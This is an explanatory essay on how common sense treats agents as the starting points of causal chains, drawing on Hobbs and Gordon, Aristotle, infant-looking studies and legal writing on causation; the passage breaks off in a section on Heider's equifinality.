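# What makes an entity an agent: starting causes in common sense and causes in mechanistic explanation

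## Two ways to explain a dog crossing a room

An agent, in the widest everyday sense, is an entity that can make something happen of its own accord. A woman who opens a window is an agent, and so is a dog that walks across a room, but the window and the floor are not. Philosophers, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists don't all define the word the same way, but their definitions often include the idea that an agent starts things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports wide agreement that agency involves initiating an action, but a standing dispute over what it means to initiate one. Part of the difficulty is that physiologists trace an animal's movements to earlier events inside and outside its body, and those events also have causes.

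A dog dozing on a rug gets up and walks to the kitchen door. Somebody upstairs hears claws on the floorboards and asks what made the noise. "The dog" is a complete answer, and hardly anyone would then ask what made the dog do it. A physiologist could give a much longer answer. A bag rustled in the kitchen, the sound moved the dog's eardrums, nerve cells in the inner ear fired and set off others in the brain, signals ran down the spinal cord, and muscles in four legs contracted in the right order. In this explanation, the dog is part of a chain of causes that was under way before it moved, and the physiologist could trace the chain further back, to the hand on the bag.

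The example of the walking dog comes from *Causality*, a draft chapter by Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Gordon, two computer scientists at the University of Southern California who published *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* in 2017. In a short passage headed "Agents and Agenthood", they observe that people view some entities as capable of starting a causal chain. *Causality* calls this view "scientifically inaccurate", since events in the dog's brain caused it to stand up and walk. But the view pervades commonsense reasoning. People say that the dog caused the walking and "don't necessarily expect to find anterior causes". Hobbs and Gordon call any entity that people view this way an agent, and agenthood is the property of being one.

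### Chains, starts and background

An event is something that happens at a time, such as a rustle, a step or the firing of a nerve cell. A causal chain is a series of events in which each helps to bring about the next. An anterior cause is an earlier cause that helped bring about a given cause in the chain. For example, the rustle is an anterior cause of the firing in the dog's ear. An initiating cause is one that people treat as the start of the chain, without expecting or looking for anything anterior to it. Because this depends on how people treat the cause and not on what actually preceded it, a cause can be an initiating cause for the people in the house and still have a long line of anterior causes.

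People also leave out background conditions, which the effect needs but which people take for granted and do not call its cause. Hobbs and Gordon give the example of a light switch. When somebody flips the switch and the light comes on, people say that the flip caused it, although the bulb also had to be intact, the wires had to connect, and the city had to have power. For the dog, background conditions include a solid floor and a working heart. A background condition need not be an anterior cause. The wiring was sound when somebody flipped the switch, but it did not bring about the flip.

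Everyday explanations often leave out the middle of a causal chain as well, so the gap in "the dog did it" is not unusual. Hobbs and Gordon point out that when somebody drops a vase and it breaks, people think of its hitting the ground as the direct cause of the breaking and do not imagine stresses inside the ceramic. The dog differs from the vase because people also lose interest in what came before it, whereas anyone who finds a broken vase will ask how it came to fall.

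A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, their activities and their organisation to explain what the system does, whereas "the dog did it" mentions only the whole animal. The physiologist has to say how the parts connect as well as list the events in order, because the same firing in the ear could have led to a turn of the head, or to nothing, if the dog's nerves had been connected differently or the dog had just eaten.

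### Why write down an inaccurate view?

Hobbs and Gordon studied how people reason about one another, as their book's subtitle, *How People Think People Think*, indicates. They did not dispute brain science. USC Viterbi's *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (2017), the university's announcement of the book, describes fifteen years of work on a framework to help computers understand human emotions, beliefs, planning and memory. In *The Commonsense Psychology Resource Page*, Gordon describes the research as "Studying the way people think they think". A theory of that kind has to match people's reasoning, including their mistakes, just as an accurate account of folk astronomy would have the sun going around the earth.

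The passage on agents also serves a purpose in the rest of the book. According to *Encoding Commonsense Knowledge*, Hobbs's note on the project for the Information Sciences Institute, the two men first drafted their theories of thinking, then wrote the theories these relied on, including causality. The later chapters needed something that could have beliefs and carry out plans, and the causality chapter supplies it, which helps explain why the passage is so brief. It cites no experiment on what people expect when they see a dog get up, and no physiology beyond the one clause about the brain. It should be treated only as a report of how common sense seems to two careful observers.

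Hobbs and Gordon treat people as the prime examples of agents, but also include robots and other intelligent software, the higher animals, organisations, and fictional beings such as gods, ghosts and goblins. They reserve emotions and human sense organs for persons, and give agents in general whatever anything capable of cognition would have. People talk and reason about all these agents in a common way, despite biological differences as large as that between a ghost with no brain and a company with many.

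Robots are the most telling test of whether something can still be an agent when the earlier causes of its movements are available. The engineer who built a simple robot can often log the steps that led to each movement, yet people still count robots as agents. This suggests, but doesn't show, that available earlier causes aren't enough to disqualify an agent, because most people who talk about robots as agents are not the engineers and have never seen the log.

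### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that the dog started the walking might have any of these in mind:

- People do not look for an anterior cause of what the dog did.
- People believe that there is no anterior cause.
- There is no anterior cause.

These claims are about a habit of inquiry, a belief, and the dog itself, so each needs different evidence. We can study the habit by observing where people stop asking questions, and the belief by asking people what they think or finding out some other way. Neither method provides information about what happened inside the dog.

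People can have the habit of not looking for an earlier cause without believing that there is none. Suppose a dog's owner sees it walk to the kitchen, remarks that the dog has gone to the kitchen, and asks nothing more. If someone suggests that the dog must have heard the bag, or that something must have happened in its brain, she agrees at once. She did not look for an earlier cause, but she does not believe that there was none, and in fact there was one. She may just have needed no further explanation, like someone who explains a light coming on by the switch without denying that the wiring played a part.

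The claims differ in other ways too. A vet whose patient paces all night does look for an earlier cause, and perhaps finds a sore hip, so the habit of not looking for one has exceptions even with dogs. A person might also sincerely believe that the dog's walk had no cause, and that belief would be false if nerve cells in the dog's head had fired in the usual way.

The causality chapter's charge of inaccuracy holds only if people believe that nothing earlier caused the dog to move. Viewing the dog as "capable of initiating a causal chain" sounds like holding a belief about it. Not necessarily expecting to find earlier causes is weaker and close to a habit, and only a belief can be inaccurate. If people simply don't ask what moved the dog, the events in its brain don't show that they are wrong. Showing that people do hold the belief would require evidence about what they think. Hobbs and Gordon's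 axioms are more cautious than their prose, because the axioms leave open whether an agent's willing has prior causes.

The remark about the brain also leaves a gap, because the brain is part of the dog. A defender of "the dog did it" can accept the physiologist's whole account of the nerve cells and reply that those events are the dog starting to walk. To show that the causal chain does not start in the dog, one has to trace it back to events outside the dog, in the kitchen.

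### Aristotle, Ibn Sīnā and the grammar of agents

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle traced the movement of animals back to causes outside them. His *Physics* argues that there has always been motion, and animals look like a counterexample. An animal lies still and then walks, though nothing outside appears to have set it moving. If motion can begin from nothing in an animal, perhaps it can in the universe as a whole. Aristotle rejects this objection because some part of the animal's body is always already moving, and the cause of that part's motion may be the environment. The environment produces motions in the body, some of these set the intellect or the appetite in motion, and the intellect or appetite then moves the whole animal. He later gives the example of food. Animals sleep while they digest it, then wake and move about when the nourishment spreads through the body, so the first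 source of that movement came from outside.

Aristotle still thought that animals can properly be said to move themselves, but only in the sense that something in the animal moves the rest. In an animal, as in a ship, he separated what causes the motion from what undergoes it. *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) describes how he thought this happens. The animal perceives something that it wants or wants to avoid. Its body heats up if the thing is pleasant and chills if it is painful, and this change is the bodily side of desire. Further processes in the body, of which the animal is unaware, turn the change of temperature into a push on the limbs. Nobody now believes that heating and chilling work this way, but the account has the outline of a mechanistic explanation. The large difference is that Aristotle thought the soul, whose perceiving begins the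 process, does not itself undergo any motion. He called such a starting point an unmoved mover.

Readers of Aristotle have long wondered how an animal can move itself if food and weather move it too. In *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, Coren (2019) answers that Aristotle saw no conflict. He gives the example of a duck in a creek, which, unlike a torn rag carried by the water, can resist the current, climb onto a rock or fly somewhere it chooses. Yet the duck depends on the water to hold it up, on working eyes and ears, and on digestion and breathing that it does not control. On Coren's reading, the duck directs its own motion while depending on all these things. In terms of the three claims, Aristotle denied that animals move without anterior causes but still called them self-movers.

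The eleventh-century philosopher Ibn Sīnā was more critical of how people ordinarily talk about causes. According to Pasnau's *Who killed the causality of things?*, he thought that calling a builder the cause of a house rested on a misunderstanding. The builder's motion causes the materials to move. When he stops, they stop, and their stopping in the right place causes them to be combined, which gives them the shape of a house. The builder's motions have prior causes that fully account for them, so unless one goes all the way back to God, there is no special reason to call any member of the series its start. Hobbs and Gordon make nearly the same point about the dog and its brain.

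Pasnau also notes that most philosophers now take causes to be events, whereas in the older tradition a thing, such as a builder or a dog, could be a cause. On the modern view, "the dog caused the walking" must be shorthand for a statement about events in the dog. Defenders of agent causation, the view that an agent itself can be a cause, deny that such sentences can always be restated as claims about events.

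Linguists have also described the starting role, without having to decide whether anything really starts. According to the linguist DeLancey, Charles Fillmore was among those who brought the study of case back into linguistic theory in the 1960s. Case in this sense is the role that a noun plays in what the verb describes, whatever endings or word order a language uses to mark it. In "the dog opened the door with its paw", the paw has the instrumental role and the dog has the role that Fillmore named the agentive. In 1968 he defined the agentive as the "typically animate perceived instigator" of the action. The word "perceived" ties the role to how speakers see the event, so a speaker who knows all about the rustling bag still gives the dog the agentive role, and makes no mistake of grammar or physiology. Hobbs and Gordon adopt the role but leave out "perceived", defining the agent of an event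 as an agent that causes it. They don't need the word because their whole theory is about how people see things.

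## How people recognise things that move by themselves

To say that a dog started the walking, people must first see the dog, rather than the rug or the floor, as the thing that started it. They do this so quickly that they rarely notice, so psychologists have studied it using films of cardboard triangles and by showing babies a beanbag flying over a wall. When people see something move without a visible push, they take it to be self-propelled, meaning that it starts to move, or changes its motion, without visible contact from anything else. They then assume that something inside it supplies the motion. If the object cannot move itself, like a beanbag, they suppose instead that somebody out of sight threw it.

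### Triangles, a door and a dot

Heider and Simmel (1944) made the best-known film in this research for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. It lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They made the shapes from cardboard and shifted them slightly between exposures. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. Many told a story in which two men fight over a woman.

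The study's other two groups provide weaker evidence, because Heider and Simmel told them to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Their answers do show how much viewers agreed. Of the 36 women in the second group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. The 44 women in the third group saw the film backwards, and their stories varied much more.

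The women could describe the triangles as characters without believing they were alive. One of them wrote a mock romance about a villain, a hero and a "sweet circle", and apologised for not catching the exact conversation. She knew she was watching shapes, so the film is evidence about how movements look to people, not about what they think caused them.

When the large triangle in the film shuts the door, the two move together while touching, so viewers can't tell from that movement alone which is pushing the other. Yet they always said that the triangle moved the door, even when they saw the film in reverse. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the door moves only when a shape is touching it but the shapes often move alone. Viewers therefore, they argued, treat the shapes as "potential origins of movement". They predicted that viewers would have seen the door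 push the triangle if the door had moved independently elsewhere in the film and the triangle had never moved alone, but they did not make a film to test this.

To tell which shape hit the other, viewers went by which moved first, whereas with the door they relied on what they had seen each thing do at other times. In the forward film, the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops, and the small one moves off in the same direction, as if punched. In the reversed film, the small triangle seems to do the hitting.

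Albert Michotte, a Belgian psychologist, studied collisions of this kind in the 1940s. In his launching displays, one shape moves up to another and stops, the second moves off, and viewers see the first as making the second move. He also made a bar that stretched forward at the front and then drew in its rear, and viewers saw it crawl like a caterpillar. According to *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events* (Muentener and Schulz, 2014), small gaps in space or delays in time are enough to stop infants from seeing a launching collision as causal.

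When people see one object launch another, they perceive a cause, but not yet an initiating cause. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing Who Dunnit*, use the example of a billiards shot. A hand moves the cue, the cue hits the white ball, and the white ball hits the red one. The white ball is a cause only during that collision, and people know that it had to be hit first. But they expect hands to be able to start movements in general. A person who is carried, tripped or thrown in the air is being moved by something else, but is still the sort of thing that starts movements.

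A single moving dot can look alive. In experiments published in 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed people a dot that moved across an otherwise empty display and changed its speed or direction once. They asked viewers to think of the dots as particles under a microscope and to rate each on a seven-point scale from definitely not alive to definitely alive. The more the dot sped up and the more sharply it turned, the more alive it looked. *Motion Context and Animacy* replicated this result and then added a stationary rectangle. When the dot changed course just as it reached the rectangle, viewers tended not to see the change as the intentional movement of something alive, whether or not the dot left at the angle of a real bounce.

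The rectangle leaves the dot's path unchanged but affects whether the viewer can find an outside cause for the turn. In later experiments, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) placed a second, motionless dot near the moving one's path. *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* reports that surroundings can strengthen the impression of life as well as weaken it, and that viewers' judgments of whether the dot was alive correlated with their judgments of whether it moved intentionally. People seem to do something like a quick search for an outside push, and when they find none, they credit the movement to the thing itself.

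### A source of energy inside

Adults have spent years watching dogs and billiard balls, so their judgments may simply reflect experience. Infants have had less time to learn, but they cannot say what they think, so researchers measure how long they look at events. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. If one group looks longer at an event than another group does, the two groups probably expected different things. Infants can also look longer at something simply because it is new, so the conclusions depend heavily on the comparison groups.

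The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed that when infants see something start or change its motion by itself, they credit it with an internal source of energy. *The Origins of Object Knowledge* (Baillargeon, Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2009) describes this idea and a long series of tests of it. In an early test, Amanda Woodward and her colleagues showed seven-month-olds one human-sized pillar moving towards another. The infants looked longer when the first pillar stopped short and the second set off anyway than when the pillars collided. They showed no such difference when two people took the place of the pillars. But people and pillars differ in many ways besides the ability to move, so the infants might have been relying on what they knew about people.

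In *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) showed two groups of five-month-olds the same small box, covered in red felt with a lace skirt that hid the motor. Half of the infants saw a gloved hand hit the box and set it moving, and the other half saw it start by itself. All of them then saw the box travel to the right and come back. In one version it turned around after seeming to hit a wall, and in the other the wall stood further away and the box reversed in open space. Infants who had seen the hand start the box looked longer when it reversed in open space. Those who had seen it start by itself looked about equally, and only briefly, at both versions.

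In another experiment, six-month-olds saw the box vanish from behind a screen. Infants who had seen the box move by itself looked for less time if there was a second screen nearby, apparently because they supposed the box had slipped behind it. Infants who took the box to be inert looked equally long with or without the second screen. Infants were also not surprised when the self-propelled box stayed put after something hit it, or stayed in mid-air after a hand let go of it, but they looked longer when an inert box did the same.

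Babies have specific expectations about a box that moves by itself, rather than simply being confused by it. Baillargeon and colleagues report that five-month-olds who had seen a box start by itself looked longer when it apparently passed straight through a solid block than when it passed under a table. In other experiments, infants accepted that a self-propelled box might tilt its flaps while out of sight, but not that a flap might move to the other side of the box. They also looked longer if a self-propelled object disappeared with nowhere to hide. The infants accepted a wide range of events, and those they did not accept were mostly ones that a supply of energy would not help to produce.

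Energy of this kind could act on other things too. Infants of about five months saw a large platform move by itself, then saw a hand press a small box against the platform's side and let go. They did not look longer when the box stayed up with nothing beneath it, as if the platform could hold it there. They did look longer when the platform stood ten centimetres away and the box hung in the air.

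The infants cannot know how a platform with no hands would hold a box. Baillargeon and colleagues say that infants have an abstract explanation without a mechanism. They compare the infants to an adult who sees an unfamiliar insect crawl over a table and then take off. The adult isn't astonished, and concludes that the insect can fly. Similarly, people who say that something in the dog makes it go don't explain how it does so. Such an explanation also leaves open what, if anything, started the inner source.

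It is harder to show that infants think of something like energy than to show that they treat self-propelled and inert boxes differently. A rule that self-propelled things can do more than inert ones, within certain limits, would predict many of the same looking times. The energy proposal has the advantage of explaining why the limits fall where they do.

Some evidence suggests that infants have expectations about what is inside objects that move by themselves. Peipei Setoh and three colleagues found in 2013 that eight-month-olds expect a self-propelled object with fur not to be hollow. But Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, lists body covering among the features that very young infants use to identify animate agents, so the infants might have expected the object to be full because they took it for an animal, not because they expect anything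 that moves to have something inside.

Infants also remember which things move by themselves. In *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*, infants saw one wind-up toy animal move by itself and saw an experimenter move another by hand. Later, when both toys stood still, the infants looked longer at the one that had moved by itself, even after a fifteen-minute delay. They therefore appear to treat the ability to move as something the toy keeps when it is still. The infants learned less reliably when the toys were unfamiliar or lacked faces and body parts, which suggests that they relied on more than movement.

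By five months, infants have already seen many hands and pets move. To find out whether animals need such experience to respond to self-started motion, Elena Mascalzoni, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara in 2010 tested newly hatched chicks that had not yet seen anything move. The chicks watched an animation in which one object started moving by itself and struck another, which then moved away. Given a choice between the two, the chicks tended to approach the object that had moved by itself. This preference disappeared when the start of the object's movement was hidden. This is good evidence that a chick's brain responds to self-started motion before the chick has had a chance to learn about it. It is weaker evidence about people, and preferring to approach an object falls well short of treating it as the start of a causal chain. A chick has to find its mother soon after hatching, so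 approaching whatever moves by itself would be useful even if the chick had no idea of causes.

### Somebody behind the wall

When an object that cannot move itself flies into view, people look for whatever sent it. An adult who sees a shoe fly over a fence concludes at once that somebody threw it. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) tested whether infants do the same.

Forty twelve-month-olds first played with a red beanbag so that they would know it was inert. They then watched it repeatedly fly over a low wall and land on a small stage, always from the same side. The experimenter who threw it wore a black glove and stayed out of sight. After the last throws, 20 of the infants saw a bare human arm come onto the stage, either from the beanbag's side or from the opposite side. They looked for 6.1 seconds on average when the arm came from the beanbag's side and 8.1 seconds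 when it came from the opposite side, and 16 of the 20 looked longer when it came from the opposite side. The other 20 infants saw a toy train roll in instead, and looked for about the same time whichever side it came from, 7.6 and 7.7 seconds.

The train result ruled out the simplest explanation, that infants expect everything to come from the same side. To test whether they instead expect a hand near any flying object, the researchers replaced the beanbag with a small furry puppet with legs and googly eyes. The 16 infants in this experiment had first watched the puppet jump across the stage by itself. They did not look longer when the hand appeared on the wrong side. They looked slightly longer when it came from the puppet's side, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A third experiment repeated the beanbag result in 40 ten-month-olds, including those who had only looked at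 the beanbag without holding it.

Saxe and colleagues connect these results with two rules from earlier work by Thomas Shultz. When an inert thing moves, people assume that something outside it caused the movement, but when an agent moves, they expect "no external cause". The second rule is very close to what Hobbs and Gordon say about the dog, with the important difference that it excludes only external causes. The experiment shows only when infants stop looking for a cause outside a thing. An infant who doesn't expect a hand behind the puppet may still assume that something inside the puppet made it jump, and on Leslie's account she does.

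In their discussion, the researchers speculate that infants assume every system has a primary cause, which is an agent. Infants' expectation of a person behind one beanbag does not show that they hold such a general belief in initiating causes.

The arm was also new to the infants when it first came on stage, and novelty alone made them look. In the 2007 study, Saxe and colleagues therefore reversed the order. Twenty infants of about nine and a half months first got used to seeing beanbags fly out from behind two screens. Then the screens came down to show a motionless hand behind one and a toy train behind the other, and went up again. When a beanbag next flew out, the infants looked for 8.3 seconds if it came from the train's side and 5.7 seconds if it came from the hand's. Fourteen of the 20 looked longer at the train's side. The effect came entirely from the 12 infants who had lost interest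 in the repeated throws as intended, 11 of whom showed it. Only three of the other eight did. With so few infants, that split calls for a little caution, though those eight seem to have paid less attention from the start.

Babies also see hands throw things every day, so a further experiment in the same study replaced the hand with a self-moving puppet. The puppet was about the size of the beanbag and had no arms, but infants still expected the beanbag to come from the puppet's side rather than the train's. They probably hadn't learned this from watching puppets throw things. In the last experiment, even seven-month-olds used the beanbag's flight to work out which of two boxes held a hand and which held a block.

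Muentener and Schulz object that an infant might find a hand on one side more plausible than a hand on the other without having supposed, before any hand appeared, that the beanbag's motion had a cause. They tested two-year-olds, who can act as well as look. A box lit up, either after the experimenter touched it or apparently by itself. A rod connected the box to a button, but the toddlers never saw the button turn on the light. When the experimenter later pressed the button, 11 of 16 toddlers who had seen the light come on by itself looked towards the light, compared with 4 of 16 who had seen her touch the box. In another version, the experimenter asked the toddlers to turn on the light themselves. Thirteen of 16 went for the button first if the light had seemed to come on by itself, compared with 6 of 16 if it had not.

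These toddlers seem to have wanted a cause for the light and to have accepted the first good candidate. We can't tell from the study whether they assumed a hidden cause as soon as the light came on or became interested in the button only when they saw it. Lights and boxes are also the easiest case, because people build them with switches. Older children describe hidden causes explicitly. In a classic experiment that Muentener and Schulz describe, five-year-olds saw a jack-in-the-box that seemed to go off by itself, and none of them accepted that it had. They suggested wires, remote controls and "invisible batteries". A battery is an inner source, so a child who gives that answer can still believe there was a cause after finding none outside the box.

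The final experiment in that study removed the button. Nine of the 16 toddlers who had seen the light come on by itself refused to play with the toys, compared with 3 of 16 in the other group. Those who did play spent nearly all their time on the light box. The researchers had warned that this might happen. Adults see things every day that they cannot explain, assume that these have causes, and hardly ever look for them, because searching would take too much effort. The dog's owner may also be assuming that there is a cause without looking for it.

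### Whether moving by itself is enough

The psychologist David Premack made a stronger claim than Leslie. He held that people automatically perceive self-started motion as intentional, so anything they see move by itself seems to have a goal. Leslie's inner source of energy does not imply this, since a thing can have energy inside it without wanting anything.

Most of the evidence from infants goes against Premack. A group led by Susan Johnson showed twelve-month-olds a green, fuzzy blob that moved by itself to one of two toys, always the same one. If the infants had thought the blob wanted that toy, they should have looked longer when the toys changed places and the blob went to the other one, but they did not. When the blob instead began each trip facing between the toys and then turned towards one, as if choosing, the infants did look longer when it later switched. They also looked longer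 if the blob had first "conversed" with an experimenter by beeping when she finished speaking. They did not look longer if the blob had beeped while she sat silent, or if she had talked to it and it never answered. Baillargeon and colleagues, who review these experiments, conclude that infants treat something as an agent only if its movements seem both to come from itself and to have a purpose.

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have studied a different sign of purpose: whether something takes an efficient route. In one of Csibra's experiments, infants of six and a half months repeatedly saw a self-propelled box go around an obstacle to reach a target. When he removed the obstacle, infants who had always seen the box take the same detour showed no sign of expecting it to go straight to the target. Infants who had seen it go sometimes around the left end of the obstacle and sometimes around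 the right did expect the straight path. The box moved by itself in both cases, but infants seemed to treat its movement as an attempt to reach the target only when its route had varied.

Gergely and Csibra also concluded, more radically, that infants sort events rather than things. On this view, an infant recognises efficient actions without first dividing the world into agents and objects. Saxe and colleagues reply that their infants did make this division, since they accepted a hand but not a train as the source of the beanbag's flight, even though neither was doing anything efficient. The reply seems right for hands, which infants know well. For a new object, an infant may have only its behaviour to go on.

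Self-started movement isn't necessary for infants to see something as an agent either. Baillargeon and colleagues tested fourteen-month-olds with a box that beeped in reply to an experimenter but never moved. When a hand released the box in mid-air and it didn't fall, these infants looked longer than infants who had seen it move by itself, so they apparently took it to be inert. Yet when it beeped at one toy and stayed silent at another, they treated it as preferring the first toy. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* draws on a larger set of studies, many of them control conditions that had attracted little attention, and concludes that simple self-started motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to see something as pursuing a goal.

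Rochel Gelman, Frank Durgin and Lisa Kaufman raised another objection to relying on motion, that people can often tell what can move itself before it moves. Preschool children can do this from pictures of unfamiliar things. They can tell a good deal from what a thing appears to be made of and whether it has legs or a face. Gelman argued that children interpret motion using broad principles about causes, such as that animals can make themselves move and objects cannot. This account fits the dog on the rug, which people know can move itself even while it is lying still.

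Toddlers' play also suggests this. *Mind the Gap* mentions earlier work with a similar set-up, in which toddlers had plenty of time to play with a block used as a moving object. They banged it but never talked to it.

These findings count against Premack, but they count less against the idea that people stop looking for outside causes once they see something move by itself. The blob and detour experiments tested whether infants expected a goal, while the beanbag experiments tested whether they expected somebody behind the movement, and an infant could expect neither. The furry puppet had eyes and legs, so it cannot show whether movement alone is enough to stop infants looking for an outside cause. The felt-covered box is better evidence because it had no face or limbs and repeated the same trip each time, which gave the infants little reason to think that it wanted anything. They still did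 not seem to need a wall or a hand to explain why it turned around.

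## Why the search for causes stops at an agent

Infants look for a hand behind a beanbag that flies over a wall, but not behind a puppet that jumps by itself. Adults do much the same with longer causal chains. In July 2018 a fire burned roughly 80 acres near Reardan, in Washington State. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Lincoln County fire sparked by sun rays shining through broken glass*, an investigator concluded that it started when a couple of panes of glass in a debris pile concentrated sunlight onto something flammable. A reader may still wonder how the glass got there. If the investigator had instead found a man who admitted starting the fire with petrol, that would have settled the cause. People might be curious about his motives, but few would say the real cause was whoever had made him angry.

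If the same man had propped up the glass on purpose, people would trace the fire back through the sunlight to him and stop there.

### The deliberate act in law

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described this pattern in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They asked what judges meant when they said they had identified the cause of a harm by common sense. A court normally begins by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but far too many things pass that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child who is conceived grows up and murders somebody. The victim would have lived if the doctor had not made the mistake, yet nobody holds the doctor responsible for the death.

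Hart and Honoré thought that ordinary people use two principles to pick a cause from the events and conditions that pass the test. One is abnormality. People say that a short circuit caused a fire, and treat the oxygen in the room as a background condition. If the fire broke out in a laboratory that takes care to keep oxygen out, they would call the oxygen the cause. The other principle gives special status to a person's free, deliberate and informed act. If such an act exploits a situation that somebody else created, it "negatives causal connection" between the earlier conduct and the harm. People trace an effect back through physical events to a deliberate act, but they are reluctant to trace it further.

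The adjectives "free", "deliberate" and "informed" each exclude some acts. A man forced at gunpoint to set fire to a barn does not act freely. A man who drops a match by accident does not act deliberately, and one who pours petrol on a fire thinking it is water is not informed.

*Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) discusses an example from Hart and Honoré. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when B, acting independently of A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that because of B's act, A is not the cause of the forest fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire past the breeze to A.

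A student in a Pomona College class discussing these two stories asked why abnormality wouldn't explain both. Breezes are common in forests and people with petrol are not, so B might count as the cause only because B is unusual. But Hart and Honoré held that a deliberate act could be the cause even when it was natural and probable. Their only evidence was their own sense of how people talk, and the legal scholar Jane Stapleton objected that their examples were persuasive but proved nothing about ordinary speakers.

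### Experiments on chains of causes

Psychologists have since tested the idea with stories. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) describes four experiments with causal chains that ended badly, such as in a forest fire. Participants judged how well each event explained the outcome, how much it changed the outcome's probability, and how far society could control such events. They rated voluntary actions as better explanations than physical causes. Summers reports that, in stories based on the burning bracken, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind, and more to a person who lit the fire than to lightning.

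The comparison with lightning partly answers the student, since lightning strikes are unusual too. But a person who starts a forest fire also breaks a rule, which lightning cannot do, and rule-breaking affects causal judgments even when both possible causes are people. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the statement that the assistant did. Both had acted voluntarily and done what they usually did, so neither choice nor rarity explains the difference.

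*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) examined how far back people trace an outcome by comparing chains that began with a physical event to chains that began with a human action. When every event was physical, people tended to prefer the most recent cause. When the earlier cause was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action.

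This result shows that people trace causes back to a deliberate act, but Hart and Honoré also claimed that people trace them no further. To test that claim, an experimenter has to look at the ratings of whatever came before the act. If they are right, the rating of A's cigarette in the bracken story should fall more when B pours the petrol than when a breeze revives the flames.

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, used sequences of events that led to harm and varied whether the candidate causes were intentional. People rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. They also rated later events higher than earlier ones, and actions higher when the person could have foreseen the results. Intention therefore affects these judgments beyond the presence of a person in the chain, as the word "deliberate" in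 Hart and Honoré's principle suggests.

Most of these stories end in harm, and people who read about harm are probably looking for someone to blame, but a dog that walks to the kitchen has done nothing wrong. Strickland, Silver and Keil (2016), in *The texture of causal construals*, provide evidence closer to the dog's case, because they asked people how many causes an event had. People estimated fewer causes for psychological events than for physical ones, but did not show the same difference when they estimated effects. They were also more likely to think of physical events as having a chain of causes. In the last experiment, describing an ambiguous event in psychological or physical terms was enough to change the pattern. This fits Hobbs and Gordon's remark about anterior causes, although expecting fewer causes is not the same as expecting none.

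### Whether the act makes the outcome more likely

People may stop at an agent's act simply because it changes the chance of the outcome more than any earlier event. Suppose a landowner sacks a worker, the worker sets fire to the landowner's forest, and a breeze spreads the flames. Suppose also that the forest's chance of burning down is 1 per cent on an ordinary day, 2 per cent after the sacking, 80 per cent after the worker lights the fire, and 90 per cent after the breeze gets up. The sacking added one percentage point, the worker's act 78 and the breeze 10, so anyone who looks for the biggest change will pick the worker's act and ignore the sacking.

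The same numbers fit a fire that nobody started on purpose. Somebody dumps broken glass, which raises the chance from 1 to 2 per cent. Sunlight through the glass sets the grass alight, raising it to 80, and a breeze raises it to 90. If people care only about the size of the change, the sunlight should be as good a place to stop the search as the worker was.

The experiments count against this prediction. McClure and colleagues found that measures based on changes in probability generally failed to predict the preference for voluntary actions. Summers cites later studies in which people preferred voluntary causes even when a physical cause would have been equally likely to produce the outcome.

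The sufficiency of a cause is how likely the outcome is when the cause is present. Covariation also takes into account how likely the outcome would be without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worker's fire gives the forest an 80 per cent chance of burning down. His fire raises the chance by 79 percentage points in a wet year, when it would otherwise be 1 per cent, but by only 30 points in a drought, when it would otherwise be 50 per cent. The sufficiency of his act is 80 per cent in both years. In the second experiment by Hilton and colleagues, people's choice of cause was more closely related to sufficiency than to covariation. Sufficiency also accounted for part, but not all, of the preference for voluntary causes over physical ones.

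McClure and colleagues had also found that people's beliefs about how far society could control each kind of cause helped to explain the preference. Laws and punishments can discourage arson but have no effect on lightning. On this view, people stop at the arsonist because deterring arson could help prevent the next fire. This explains the forest fire case well, but it gives no obvious reason to stop at a dog that goes to see what is in the kitchen.

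### Whether the agent would have managed anyway

Fritz Heider, who made the film of moving triangles with Marianne Simmel, later gave another reason for treating people as special causes. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he pointed out that someone with a goal can reach it in different ways as circumstances change. He called this equifinality, meaning that different starting points and routes lead to the same end.

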